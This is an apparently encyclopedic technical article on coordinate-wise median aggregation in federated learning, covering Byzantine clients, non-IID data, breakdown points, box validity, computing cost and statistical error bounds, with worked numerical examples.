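# Coordinate-wise median aggregation in federated learning: protection against Byzantine clients and its cost when honest data differ

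## Federated learning, hostile clients and differing data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners, such as phone users or hospitals. Each participant, called a client, computes an update to the model from its own data and sends only that update to a central server. The server combines the updates into the next version of the model, usually by averaging them. But a single client that sends a false update, through a fault or on purpose, can ruin the average. Coordinate-wise median aggregation is among the simplest remedies. For each model parameter separately, the server sorts the values it has received and takes the middle one instead of the mean. This discards some of the information in the honest updates, and when honest clients hold different kinds of data, it can lead training to the wrong model even if nobody attacks.

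### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and the round that later work builds on. A model is a vector $\theta$ of $d$ numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. With $n$ clients holding $m$ data points each, a round runs as follows.

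1. The server sends the current $\theta$ to the clients, or to a random fraction of them.
2. Client $i$ computes the gradient $g_i$ of the loss on its own data. This is a vector of $d$ numbers that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises.
3. The clients send their gradients, and the server averages them.
4. The server takes a small step against the average, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i$, where $\gamma$ is the step size or learning rate.

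McMahan and colleagues call this version FedSGD. In FedAvg, their other version, each client takes several gradient steps on its own copy of the model and the server averages the resulting models. With a single local step the two versions are the same, because the average of the vectors $\theta - \gamma g_i$ is the $\theta$ of step 4. Extra local steps reduce communication. When handwritten digits were distributed randomly among clients, a small network reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds of FedAvg, compared with 626 of FedSGD. Most proofs about the median concern the gradient version, while many experiments use local updates.

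The aggregation rule is the function that turns the $n$ received vectors into one. The mean is one such rule. The median replaces it in step 3, and the rest of the round can stay the same.

### Byzantine clients

Take ten clients and a single parameter. Nine clients send a gradient of 1. The tenth wants the average to come out at −100, so it sends −1009:

$$\frac{9 \times 1 - 1009}{10} = -100.$$

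The same calculation works in every coordinate, so a client can make the average equal any vector $U$ by sending $nU$ minus the sum of the other clients' vectors. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove this for every weighted sum with non-zero weights, so choosing different non-zero weights doesn't help. A weight of zero would exclude the hostile client, but only if the server knew which client that was. The median of the same ten numbers is 1, because a value affects the median only through its rank.

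A server could spot and discard a value as extreme as −1009. But Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a few machines can still do significant damage by sending moderate values, which are hard to detect.

The standard model therefore allows a Byzantine client to send any vector, and $f$ denotes the number of such clients. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem, which Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed for distributed computing in 1982. Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine clients can collude and have full knowledge of the system, including the aggregation rule and the vectors that the others send. A client counts as Byzantine whether it has a broken sensor or is controlled by a saboteur. The model is deliberately pessimistic, since a guarantee that holds against an all-knowing adversary also holds against a faulty phone.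 Every other client is honest, which means that it follows the protocol, however unusual its data. The server is trusted but has no information about which clients are honest, and the goal of training becomes a low average loss over the honest clients alone.

No aggregation rule can meet that aim in general once half the clients are Byzantine. Suppose one of two clients is lying. Client A behaves like an honest client whose best parameter value is 0, and client B behaves like one whose best value is 3. The server must return a value within 1 of the honest client's best value. If A is honest, the answer must lie between −1 and 1; if B is honest, it must lie between 2 and 4. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any deterministic rule gives the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one. The same argument applies if a larger error is allowed, because the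 liar can place its false optimum farther away. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, prove the result this way for deterministic methods and any required accuracy, which is why the theory assumes $f < n/2$.

The condition applies to the clients in a given round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that the share of Byzantine clients in the whole population can look safe while the share in one round isn't. If 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server picks 10 at random, at least half of those 10 will be Byzantine in about one round in forty. The guarantee doesn't hold in such a round, but the model isn't necessarily ruined, since the damage also depends on what the attackers send and how the honest updates are spread.

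### How honest clients differ

Two honest clients can send very different gradients because they hold different data. The photographs and messages on one person's phone, for example, don't represent the population. Researchers call data IID (independent and identically distributed) when all clients draw from one common distribution, and non-IID or heterogeneous otherwise. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) lists several forms of heterogeneity: clients may differ in their class proportions, in what their inputs look like, in how inputs relate to labels, or in how much data they hold.

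Theory compresses all this into one number. Write $\mathcal{L}_i$ for the loss on client $i$'s data, $H$ for the set of honest clients and $\mathcal{L}_H$ for their average loss. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, assume that some $G$ exists with

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta) - \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta) \rVert^2 \le G^2 \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

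$G^2$ bounds the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean at every point in training. If three honest clients send 1, 2 and 6, the mean is 3, the squared distances are 4, 1 and 9, and their average is about 4.7. If every client had the same loss function, $G^2$ could be zero.

A single number such as $G^2$ does not show whether the differences between clients are symmetric or lopsided. The values 0.35, 3 and 5.65 have the same mean and almost exactly the same spread as 1, 2 and 6. The median of the first set equals the mean of 3, but the median of the second is 2, one unit too low. $G^2$ is therefore useful for judging how large the gap between median and mean could be, but it is a poor guide to the actual gap for a particular group of clients.

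Heterogeneity also makes attackers harder to detect. When honest gradients lie close together, an attacker must send a gradient close to them to avoid standing out. Allouah and colleagues note that the server can confuse a Byzantine client with an honest one whose data are unusual if honest gradients are scattered.

Experimenters usually simulate differing client data by dividing a public dataset unevenly. McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST images of handwritten digits by digit, cut the sorted list into 200 pieces of 300 images, and gave each of 100 clients two pieces, so most clients had only two of the ten digits. This split, which they called "pathological", slowed plain averaging even with no attacker present. A network that needed 20 rounds on randomly divided data needed 229 on this split. Training was faster on uneven data when they divided Shakespeare's plays by speaking role,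 a more natural split. The model reached its target in 41 rounds, against 192 on a balanced random split. They guessed that the few very large roles made local training more valuable. Because the split alone can change training speed, a fair test of the median has to compare it with the mean on the same split.

A Dirichlet split lets an experimenter control how much the mix of classes differs between clients. For each client, the experimenter draws class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of proportions, and assigns examples to match. All clients approach the same mixture as the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ grows, and each client's examples come from a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used this method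 to divide CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each.

Papers define $\alpha$ differently, so the same value can describe different splits. Hsu and colleagues divide $\alpha$ among the classes, so each of ten equally common classes gets a weight of $\alpha/10$. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full weight $\alpha$ and treats $\alpha = 0.5$ as severe. A short calculation shows the difference. With $\alpha = 0.5$ for every class, two random examples from one client share a class about 25% of the time, compared with 10% if the classes were perfectly even. With 0.5 divided among ten classes, the figure is 70%. For a client with equal numbers of two digits, it is 50%. Both kinds of split vary only the mix of classes and leave out the other differences that Dang and colleagues list.

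### The rules that compete with the median

An aggregation rule under attack must estimate the mean of the honest vectors from $n$ vectors, some of which may be arbitrary. Several other rules often appear alongside the median. Some need a tolerance $\hat f$, the number of Byzantine clients that the server prepares for. It may differ from the true number $f$, which the server rarely knows. The last column of the table applies each rule to five clients that send 1, 2, 4, 7 and 100 for a single parameter. If the 100 comes from a Byzantine client, the honest mean is 3.5.

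| Rule | What the server outputs | What it must set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average of all vectors | Nothing | 22.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | The middle value in each coordinate | Nothing | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | In each coordinate, the average after dropping the $\hat f$ largest and $\hat f$ smallest values | $\hat f$ (here 1) | 4.33 |
| Geometric median | The point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors | Nothing | 4 |
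| Krum | The one received vector that lies closest to its $n - \hat f - 2$ nearest neighbours, by summed squared distance | $\hat f$ (here 1) | 2 |
| Centered clipping | A starting guess plus the average deviation from it, after shortening long deviations to a fixed radius | Guess and radius (here 4 and 3) | 4.2 |

The geometric median and the ordinary median are the same in one dimension but differ in higher dimensions. There, the geometric median treats each client's vector as a whole, while the coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately and may produce a vector that no client sent.

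Krum compares each vector only with its near neighbours to guard against a particular form of collusion. Blanchard and colleagues first consider choosing the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Two Byzantine clients can defeat that rule if one sends a distant vector, which shifts the centre of the whole group, and the other sends that centre, which is then chosen. Krum ignores the distant vectors, and its proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, slightly more than an honest majority. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the best-placed vectors. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust and reports that practitioners often prefer it to Krum. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) introduced centered clipping in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, and by default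 they use the previous round's output as the starting guess. These are still the rules usually compared, and *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), which studies small groups of collaborating hospitals, reviews all of them.

### Variance and bias

Suppose all the clients draw their data from one distribution. Each honest gradient is then the true gradient plus noise, because a client's $m$ data points are only a sample. The mean averages that noise over all $n$ clients. When the noise is bell-shaped, the median typically has a higher variance around the true gradient than the mean does, but more data reduce this variance. In the error bound that Yin and colleagues prove for median-based training, every term shrinks as $m$ grows.

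Karimireddy and colleagues, in their paper on centered clipping, give a skewed distribution with mean 1.5 and median about 1.26. If each client sends one draw from it, adding clients brings the server's median closer to 1.26, so the bias doesn't average out. The bias can be reduced in this case because all the clients share the distribution. If each client sends the average of many draws instead, these averages cluster almost symmetrically around 1.5, so their median is also close to 1.5.

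Larger batches do not solve the problem when clients' data are heterogeneous. A second paper by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, gives an example with an odd number of clients, split as evenly as possible between those holding +1 and those holding −1. The true mean is close to 0, but the median is always +1 or −1. Larger batches let each client measure its own value more exactly, but they do not bring the two groups closer together.

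Longer training doesn't remove the bias either. Allouah and colleagues bound what is left after $T$ rounds, when honest clients send exact gradients of their local losses and the server uses the best step size that their analysis allows:

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta) \rVert^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*)}{T}.$$

The left side measures how far the final model $\hat\theta$ is from a point where the honest clients' average loss is flat. On the right, $L$ limits how fast the gradients can change, $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible honest loss. The aggregation rule's robustness coefficient $\kappa$ is its worst-case squared error under attack, divided by the variance of the honest vectors. Doubling $T$ halves the second term, but the first doesn't depend on $T$ and vanishes only if $G$ is zero or the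 rule makes no error. Because this is an upper bound, a particular run may end well below it. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data*, point out that a model trained with the median stops moving once the median gradient is zero, even if the mean gradient is not.

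## How the coordinate-wise median limits extreme values

The coordinate-wise median replaces the average in step 3 of the training round. Coordinate $j$ of the output is the middle one of the $n$ numbers $g_{1,j},\dots,g_{n,j}$. If $n$ is even, the server normally takes the midpoint of the two middle numbers.

### Counting ranks

Suppose seven clients send a value for one parameter. Five are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Two are Byzantine and both send 1000. The mean is about 286, while the median is the fourth smallest value, 1.1. If the attackers each send a billion instead, the mean rises to about 286 million and the median stays at 1.1, because the false values occupy the top two places either way.

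In general, let $n$ be odd, let $f < n/2$, and write $k = (n+1)/2$ for the middle position. If $h_{(r)}$ is the $r$-th smallest honest value in some coordinate, then

$$h_{(k-f)} \;\le\; \text{median} \;\le\; h_{(k)}.$$

The proof counts the values on each side of the median. Positions 1 to $k$ in the sorted list hold $k$ values no larger than the median. At most $f$ of them are false, so at least $k-f$ honest values are no larger than the median, which gives the left-hand inequality. Positions $k$ to $n$ also hold $k$ values, all at least as large as the median, and at least $k-f$ of them are honest. There are $n-f$ honest values, so the $(k-f)$-th largest has rank $(n-f)-(k-f)+1 = k$ from the bottom, which gives the right-hand inequality. For even $n$, applying the same count to both middle values shows that their midpoint lies inside the honest range.

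In the example $k=4$ and $f=2$, so the median must lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The attackers reached the upper limit by sending 1000. They could have reached the lower limit by sending −1000, or made the median 1.05 by both sending 1.05.

A weaker form of this bound is enough for some convergence proofs. *Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Distributed Learning* (2019) uses only the fact that each coordinate of the median lies between the values of two honest clients, who may differ from one coordinate to the next. Its assumptions limit the typical size of honest gradients, so the median can't get much larger, and the model's parameters stay in a bounded region during training.

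Under the full bound, the attackers' influence also grows with their number. The interval is centred on the rank of the honest median and spans $f$ ranks. With 101 clients in total and honest values that follow a bell curve, ten attackers can push the median about 0.14 standard deviations from the centre, and forty can push it about 0.94. Fifty attackers can push it to the most extreme honest value, typically about 2.25 standard deviations out. A Byzantine minority therefore keeps some influence, and it can use that influence by sending only inconspicuous values within the honest range.

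### The breakdown point

Keep the five honest values and add more and more clients that send 1000:

| False values | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 167.5 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 286.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 375.6 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 445.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 500.5 | 500.6 |
| 6 | 545.9 | 1000 |

The breakdown point of an estimate is the share of false values at which its error can become arbitrarily large. It is one half for the median and zero for the mean, since a single client can make the mean arbitrarily wrong. In the last row, the median is worse than the mean because the attackers hold the middle position and the honest values no longer affect the output.

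The protection therefore still depends on an honest majority in every round. In the earlier example of 10 clients picked from 100 that include 20 Byzantine ones, each round has a one-in-forty chance of lacking that majority. Over 100 rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is about 92%, by the formula that *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* gives for independent rounds. Attackers can also improve their odds by participating more often. If each of the 20 is four times as likely to take part as an honest client, they will make up about half of the participants on average.

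When clients are weighted by how much data they hold, the median is the value at which the running total of weight reaches one half, so its breakdown point is half the weight, not half the clients. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* describes a real skin-image dataset in which one of the six centres holds 53.4% of the training images, so the weighted median returns that centre's update every round. If that centre is the attacker, it controls the model even though it is only one of six clients.

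Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) prove in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* that the median's guarantee needs only a majority of correct values within each coordinate, which is a weaker requirement than an honest majority of clients. They consider failures that corrupt individual numbers, for instance in transmission, so that different clients' values are false in different coordinates. Suppose five clients send five parameters each, and every client has one corrupted value, each in a different coordinate. The median is then taken over four correct values and one false one in each coordinate, whereas Krum must return a damaged vector because it selects one of the vectors it receives.

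### Which rules need to know the number of attackers

The median needs no tolerance setting, whereas *PRoVeFL* (2026) lists a known upper bound on the number of Byzantine clients among the inputs to both Krum and the trimmed mean. If the tolerance is set too low, false values can distort the trimmed mean. With the seven values from the first example and tolerance $\hat f = 1$, the trimmed mean drops 0.8 and one of the 1000s, and the average of the rest is about 201. With $\hat f = 2$, it drops both false values and returns 1.1. With $\hat f = 3$, only the middle value is left, which is the median. The median is therefore the trimmed mean at its highest possible setting. It needs no estimate of $f$ because it always drops three of the seven values from each end, enough to exclude the largest minority that seven clients could contain. This reduces accuracy when the attackers are few.

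For Krum, the tolerance $\hat f$ sets the number of neighbours used in each vector's score. Under Krum's usual condition, which *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) writes as $n \ge 2f+3$, each score uses at least $f+1$ neighbours when $\hat f = f$. At most $f-1$ of a false vector's neighbours can also be false, so at least two must be honest. If a server with seven clients wrongly set $\hat f = 4$, each score would use only one neighbour, and two identical false vectors would get the best possible score.

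The table also includes Bulyan, which applies Krum repeatedly to choose $n - 2\hat f$ vectors and then takes their trimmed mean. For rules that need $f$, the last two columns assume that the server has guessed it correctly.

| Rule | Needs a tolerance | Clients required | For $f=1$ | For $f=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | No | $2f+1$ | 3 | 5 |
| Geometric median | No | $2f+1$ | 3 | 5 |
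| Trimmed mean | Yes | $2f+1$ | 3 | 5 |
| Krum | Yes | $2f+3$ | 5 | 7 |
| Bulyan | Yes | $4f+3$ | 7 | 11 |

These counts matter most in small federations. With four hospitals, *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* had to rule out Krum and Bulyan even for a single attacker, and the unweighted trimmed mean matched the median in all 500 runs checked. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) found the same match in its own four-client experiments and explains why it occurs. When the trimmed mean drops one value at each end, it averages the middle two, which is also how the median of four numbers is calculated.

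### What separate coordinates lose

The rank argument covers each coordinate by itself and says nothing about how coordinates fit together. Take three honest clients and three parameters, with no attacker:

$$(1,0,0), \quad (0,1,0), \quad (0,0,1).$$

If three honest clients send the vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, each coordinate contains one 1 and two 0s, so the median is $(0,0,0)$. The mean is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. The convex hull of the honest vectors, the set of all their weighted averages, is a triangle whose points all have coordinates summing to 1, so the median lies outside it. In training, this means that each client sends an update to a different parameter and the server changes none of them.

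This can't happen with two parameters. If $n$ is odd, a majority of clients is at or above the median in the first coordinate and a majority is in the second, and two majorities must share a client. The same holds for every combination of "above" and "below", so no straight line can separate the median from all the clients' points. With three parameters, the three majorities need not share a client, and in the example they don't. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) contains a more general version. If every client's vector satisfies $x_1 \le x_2$, so does the median, but for any linear inequality involving three or more coordinates, there are three vectors that satisfy it while their median doesn't.

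In three or more dimensions, the coordinate-wise median can fall outside the convex hull of the clients' vectors because it minimises the total Manhattan distance to them, which is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. According to *Intuitive norms are Euclidean* (2025), only ordinary straight-line distance, possibly after a linear stretching of space, always has a minimiser inside the convex hull in these dimensions.

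A related drawback is that the result depends on the choice of axes. If one axis ran along the direction $(1,1,1)$ in the example, all three clients would have the same value on it, the median would keep that value, and the output would lie inside the triangle. *Orthogonalization of multivariate location estimators* (Grübel, 1996) describes the coordinate-wise median as highly robust but dependent on the coordinates, and proposes averaging it over all rotations of the axes. The geometric median doesn't have this problem. In federated learning the axes are the model's parameters as the software stores them, and nothing about the learning task makes them better than other axes.

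Small errors also add up across coordinates. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that an attacker can send a vector that is small in every coordinate but large in overall length. For example, a shift of 0.01 in each of a million parameters has length 10. The rank bound still holds in every coordinate, but it protects the whole vector less when the honest values in each coordinate are more widely spread.

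### Box validity

One alternative is a rule whose output always lies in the convex hull of the honest vectors. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinate-Wise Median in Byzantine Federated Learning*, do not pursue this option because the known method requires $\hat f < n/(d+1)$. With that method, a model with a million parameters would need more than a million clients to withstand one attacker.

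They instead use a weaker condition called box validity, which requires the output to lie inside the smallest box that contains all the honest vectors and has sides parallel to the axes. The plain median meets this condition whenever $f < n/2$, by the rank argument. In the three-client example, the box is the unit cube, and $(0,0,0)$ is one of its corners.

Cambus and colleagues propose two algorithms that combine the median with a further step, and prove box validity for both.

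- **Minimum Diameter** looks for the $n - \hat f$ vectors that lie closest together, in the sense that the largest distance between any two of them is as small as possible. It then takes the coordinate-wise median of that group. All $\hat f$ attackers may have slipped into the group, so they must be a minority of $n - \hat f$ clients, and this gives the limit $\hat f < n/3$.
- **Hyperbox** computes two boxes. For the first, the server drops the $\hat f$ largest and $\hat f$ smallest values in each coordinate and keeps the range of the rest. The second is the smallest box that contains the medians of all groups of $n - \hat f$ vectors. The output is the midpoint of the region where the boxes overlap. Here the limit is $\hat f < n/2$.

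On the seven values from the first example, with $\hat f = 2$, Minimum Diameter selects the five honest values and returns their median, 1.0. Both of Hyperbox's boxes run from 1.0 to 1.2, so it returns 1.1, the same as the plain median. Neither algorithm withstands more attackers than the plain median does, and both need a tolerance. Minimum Diameter can do better when the false values are far away. Hyperbox's main advantage is that it extends to networks without a server, where clients exchange vectors directly and must approach agreement. Hyperbox achieves this when $\hat f < n/3$, whereas Minimum Diameter can leave two groups of honest clients stuck at different values forever.

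The experiments used ten clients, one of which reversed the sign of its gradient. With a server and evenly divided handwritten digits, the median and mean versions of Hyperbox and Minimum Diameter all reached about 91%. On CIFAR-10, the mean versions did slightly better, at 67% against 65%. When each client held at most two digits, the median versions failed to converge, while Hyperbox with the mean reached about 90% and Minimum Diameter with the mean about 80%. Without a server, both mean versions failed on evenly divided digits, while Minimum Diameter with the median reached 77% despite having no convergence guarantee. Hyperbox with the median, which has a guarantee, was unstable. Tests with one attacker and one kind of attack are weak evidence for ranking the algorithms, and these tests leave out the plain median. But the median versions' failure on two-digit clients is consistent with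 the three-client example, in which honest vectors that point in different directions cancel out.

Box validity itself forces part of this loss. The companion paper *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025) extends the triangle example to any number of clients. With ten clients, for example, nine honest ones each send a 1 in a different coordinate and 0 elsewhere, and one Byzantine client sends only zeros. Each of the nine coordinates then contains a single 1, and the server can't rule out that it came from the attacker. Any rule that guarantees box validity against one attacker, not just the median, must therefore output 0 in every coordinate, although the honest mean is $\tfrac19$ in each.

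### Computing cost

Sorting $n$ values in each of $d$ coordinates takes on the order of $dn\log n$ operations. The server needs only the middle of each sorted list, which selection algorithms can find without a full sort in time proportional to $n$ on average. As Xie and colleagues note, this reduces the total to order $dn$, the same as for the mean. Krum takes order $dn^2$ operations because it compares every pair of clients. With 100 clients, it computes 4,950 distances, each over all $d$ coordinates. The geometric median has no closed formula, but approximation algorithms come close to order $dn$.

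Hyperbox, one of the two algorithms from Cambus and colleagues, stays fast because sorting each coordinate gives the ends of both boxes. The other, Minimum Diameter, can become very slow. A direct search compares 10 groups with ten clients and $\hat f = 1$, but more than $10^{20}$ with 100 clients and $\hat f = 20$.

The plain median mainly requires more memory than averaging. A server can compute an average by adding each update to a running total and then discarding it, but to compute exact medians it has to keep all $n$ values of every coordinate until the last client has reported. For 100 clients and ten million parameters at four bytes each, that means storing 4 gigabytes instead of 40 megabytes. Each coordinate's median can be computed independently, so the server can process coordinates in parallel on multiple processors.

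## Theory: statistical error when all clients draw from the same distribution

### The cost without attackers

Suppose every client is honest and sends one number from the same bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean and the median of these $n$ numbers both estimate $\mu$ without bias, but for large $n$ their variances differ:

$$\text{mean: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \text{median: } \frac{\pi\sigma^2}{2n}.$$

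The ratio of the two, $2/\pi$ or about 0.64, is the median's statistical efficiency. A server that takes the median needs about 57% more clients to match the accuracy of one that averages. With the same number of clients, its typical error is 25% larger. The loss is smaller when there are few clients. With three, the efficiency is about 74%.

The factor comes from counting ranks. Each number has an even chance of falling below $\mu$, so the count below $\mu$ typically differs from $n/2$ by about $\sqrt{n}/2$, and the median lies about that many ranks from $\mu$. Neighbouring numbers near $\mu$ are about $1/(np)$ apart, where $p$ is the height of the probability density at $\mu$. Multiplying the number of ranks by this spacing gives a typical error of $1/(2p\sqrt{n})$ and a variance of $1/(4np^2)$. For a Gaussian, $p = 1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, so the variance is $\pi\sigma^2/(2n)$.

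The median therefore does best on distributions with a sharp peak and long tails. On the Laplace distribution, which consists of two exponential curves back to back, the median's variance is half the mean's. If 98% of the numbers come from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and 2% from another with the same centre and ten times the standard deviation, the median's variance is about $1.63\sigma^2/n$, compared with $2.98\sigma^2/n$ for the mean. On a flat distribution with no tails, the median's variance is three times the mean's.

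Long-tailed data favor the median over the mean less in federated learning, because a client normally sends an average over $m$ data points, and such averages look more Gaussian as $m$ grows. With Laplace data, the median and the mean have equal variance at two points per client, and at ten points the median's variance is about 45% larger. *Variance Reduced Median-of-Means Estimator for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Inference* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a modified median of the clients' averages that recovers some of the lost efficiency with a similar amount of computation. The paper also proves that the final estimate is approximately Gaussian, so it can be given confidence intervals.

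### The error rate under attack

Yin and colleagues work out how these errors affect a trained model when some clients are Byzantine. They assume that $nm$ data points are drawn independently from one distribution and that each of the $n$ clients holds $m$ of them. Each honest client reuses its $m$ points to compute a gradient in every round. The target is $\theta^*$, the model with the lowest average loss over the whole distribution, not just the sampled points. The main result assumes this loss is strongly convex, which means it curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction and so has a single lowest point.

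The table shows how the distance between the trained model and $\theta^*$ depends on $n$, $m$ and $f$. Each row is a sum of terms that omits constants, logarithms and the number of parameters.

| Method | Attack term | Sampling term | Skewness term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | $(f/n)/\sqrt{m}$ | $1/\sqrt{nm}$ | $1/m$ |
| Trimmed mean with tolerance $\hat f \ge f$ | $(\hat f/n)/\sqrt{m}$ | $1/\sqrt{nm}$ | none |
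| Lower bound for any method | $(f/n)/\sqrt{m}$ | $1/\sqrt{nm}$ | none |

The attack term is the share of Byzantine clients multiplied by the typical error of one client's gradient, which is of order $1/\sqrt{m}$. In the earlier example, ten attackers among 101 clients could push the median 0.14 standard deviations from the centre. If each client averages over more data, the honest values lie closer together, so 0.14 standard deviations is a smaller distance.

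No method can do better than this in general, as Yin and colleagues prove for estimating the mean of a Gaussian. Suppose the clients' averages could follow either of two Gaussians with the same spread, $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, but means that differ by $(f/n)\,\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. The two distributions overlap so much that they differ on less than a fraction $f/n$ of the clients. Byzantine clients can make up that difference, so the server can't tell which mean is correct.

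The sampling term is the ordinary error of an estimate based on $nm$ data points, and it would remain if every client were honest.

The skewness term is specific to the median. Suppose the data follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a long right tail. The average of $m$ such points also has mean 1, but its median is about $1 - 1/(3m)$. With 100 points per client, the server's median settles near 0.9967 rather than 1, however many clients take part. This gap shrinks as $m$ grows, as it does for the skewed distribution in the first section.

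### Many clients with little data

The skewness term exceeds the sampling term when there are more clients than data points per client ($n > m$). The next table ignores constants and assumes that 10% of clients are Byzantine.

| Clients $n$ | Points per client $m$ | Attack term | Sampling term | Skewness term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
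| 100,000 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.0003 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |

With 1,000 clients, the skewness term is three times the sampling term when each client has 100 points, but only a third of it when each has 10,000. The second and third rows both have ten million data points in total, but spreading them over 100,000 clients instead of 1,000 makes the skewness term a hundred times larger. The median is therefore weak when there are many clients with little data each. This can easily happen in a phone application, but would not with a few hospitals that each have thousands of records.

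Constants can move the crossover considerably. For the exponential data above, 1,000 clients of 100 points give a bias of 0.0033, about equal to the plain mean's random error of 0.0032. With 100,000 such clients, the bias is ten times the random error. The skewness term becomes less important under attack, since the attack term is larger whenever $f/n$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 10% Byzantine clients at 100 points per client.

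The trimmed mean's bound has no skewness term, but its attack term depends on the tolerance $\hat f$ rather than the true number of attackers, so the bound worsens if the server sets the tolerance too high. By these orders of magnitude, the trimmed mean has the better bound only if the server overestimates the Byzantine share by less than $1/\sqrt{m}$, or ten percentage points when $m = 100$. The proof for the trimmed mean also assumes that the gradients are sub-exponential, meaning roughly that extreme values become rare at least as fast as under an exponential distribution. For the median, Yin and colleagues assume only bounded variance and bounded skewness.

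Zhao, Yu and Wan (2024), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, consider the median's weak case "quite likely in practice" and offer a rule that avoids it without knowing $f$. The server picks the point that minimizes the total penalty on its distances to the clients' vectors. The penalty is quadratic in the distance up to a threshold and linear beyond it, so the rule gives the mean when the threshold is very high and the geometric median when it is near zero. The right threshold is about the size of an honest client's typical error, which depends on how much data the client has, not on the number of attackers. Under the sub-exponential assumption, the error matches the lower bound in its dependence on $n$ and $m$, up to logarithms, and also in $f$ as long as the attackers aren't close to half the clients.

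Zhao and colleagues test the new rule with 500 clients, 100 of them Byzantine, and four kinds of attack. In a simulated regression with only 20 points per client, the median withstood the attacks but was generally less accurate than the new rule. On the MNIST digits, with 120 images per client, it was only slightly less accurate. These results fit the rough sizes of the error terms. The skewness term is 0.05 in the regression and about 0.008 on MNIST, where the attack term is larger, at about 0.018. But with 200 Byzantine clients and an attack designed against the trimmed mean, the median was far less accurate than the new rule on MNIST.

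### From ranks to a trained model

The proof for the median extends the calculation with ranks. Take one coordinate of the gradient at one fixed model, and let $\mu$ be its true value. Three things can separate the median from $\mu$, each measured as a share of the ranks:

- Byzantine clients can shift it by at most $f/n$.
- By chance, too many or too few honest values may fall on one side. This share stays below $\sqrt{t/(n-f)}$ except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as $t$ grows.
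- The honest averages are not exactly Gaussian. The Berry–Esseen theorem limits the resulting error in any probability to $0.4748\,S/\sqrt{m}$. Here $S$ is the absolute skewness, the average of $|x-\mu|^3$ over single data points divided by $\sigma^3$.

To turn a share of ranks into a distance, the proof uses the density of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, as in the case without attackers. With probability at least $1 - 4e^{-2t}$,

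$$|\text{median} - \mu| \le C\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}\left(\frac{f}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{t}{n-f}} + 0.4748\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{m}}\right).$$

The factor $C$ is about 4 as long as the bracket is at most one third. Multiplying out the bracket gives the attack, sampling and skewness terms. Yin and colleagues note that earlier analyses of such medians showed only that the result is as accurate as one honest client. The error bound in those analyses, of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, didn't fall as more clients joined. The Gaussian approximation makes it possible to prove a bound that does.

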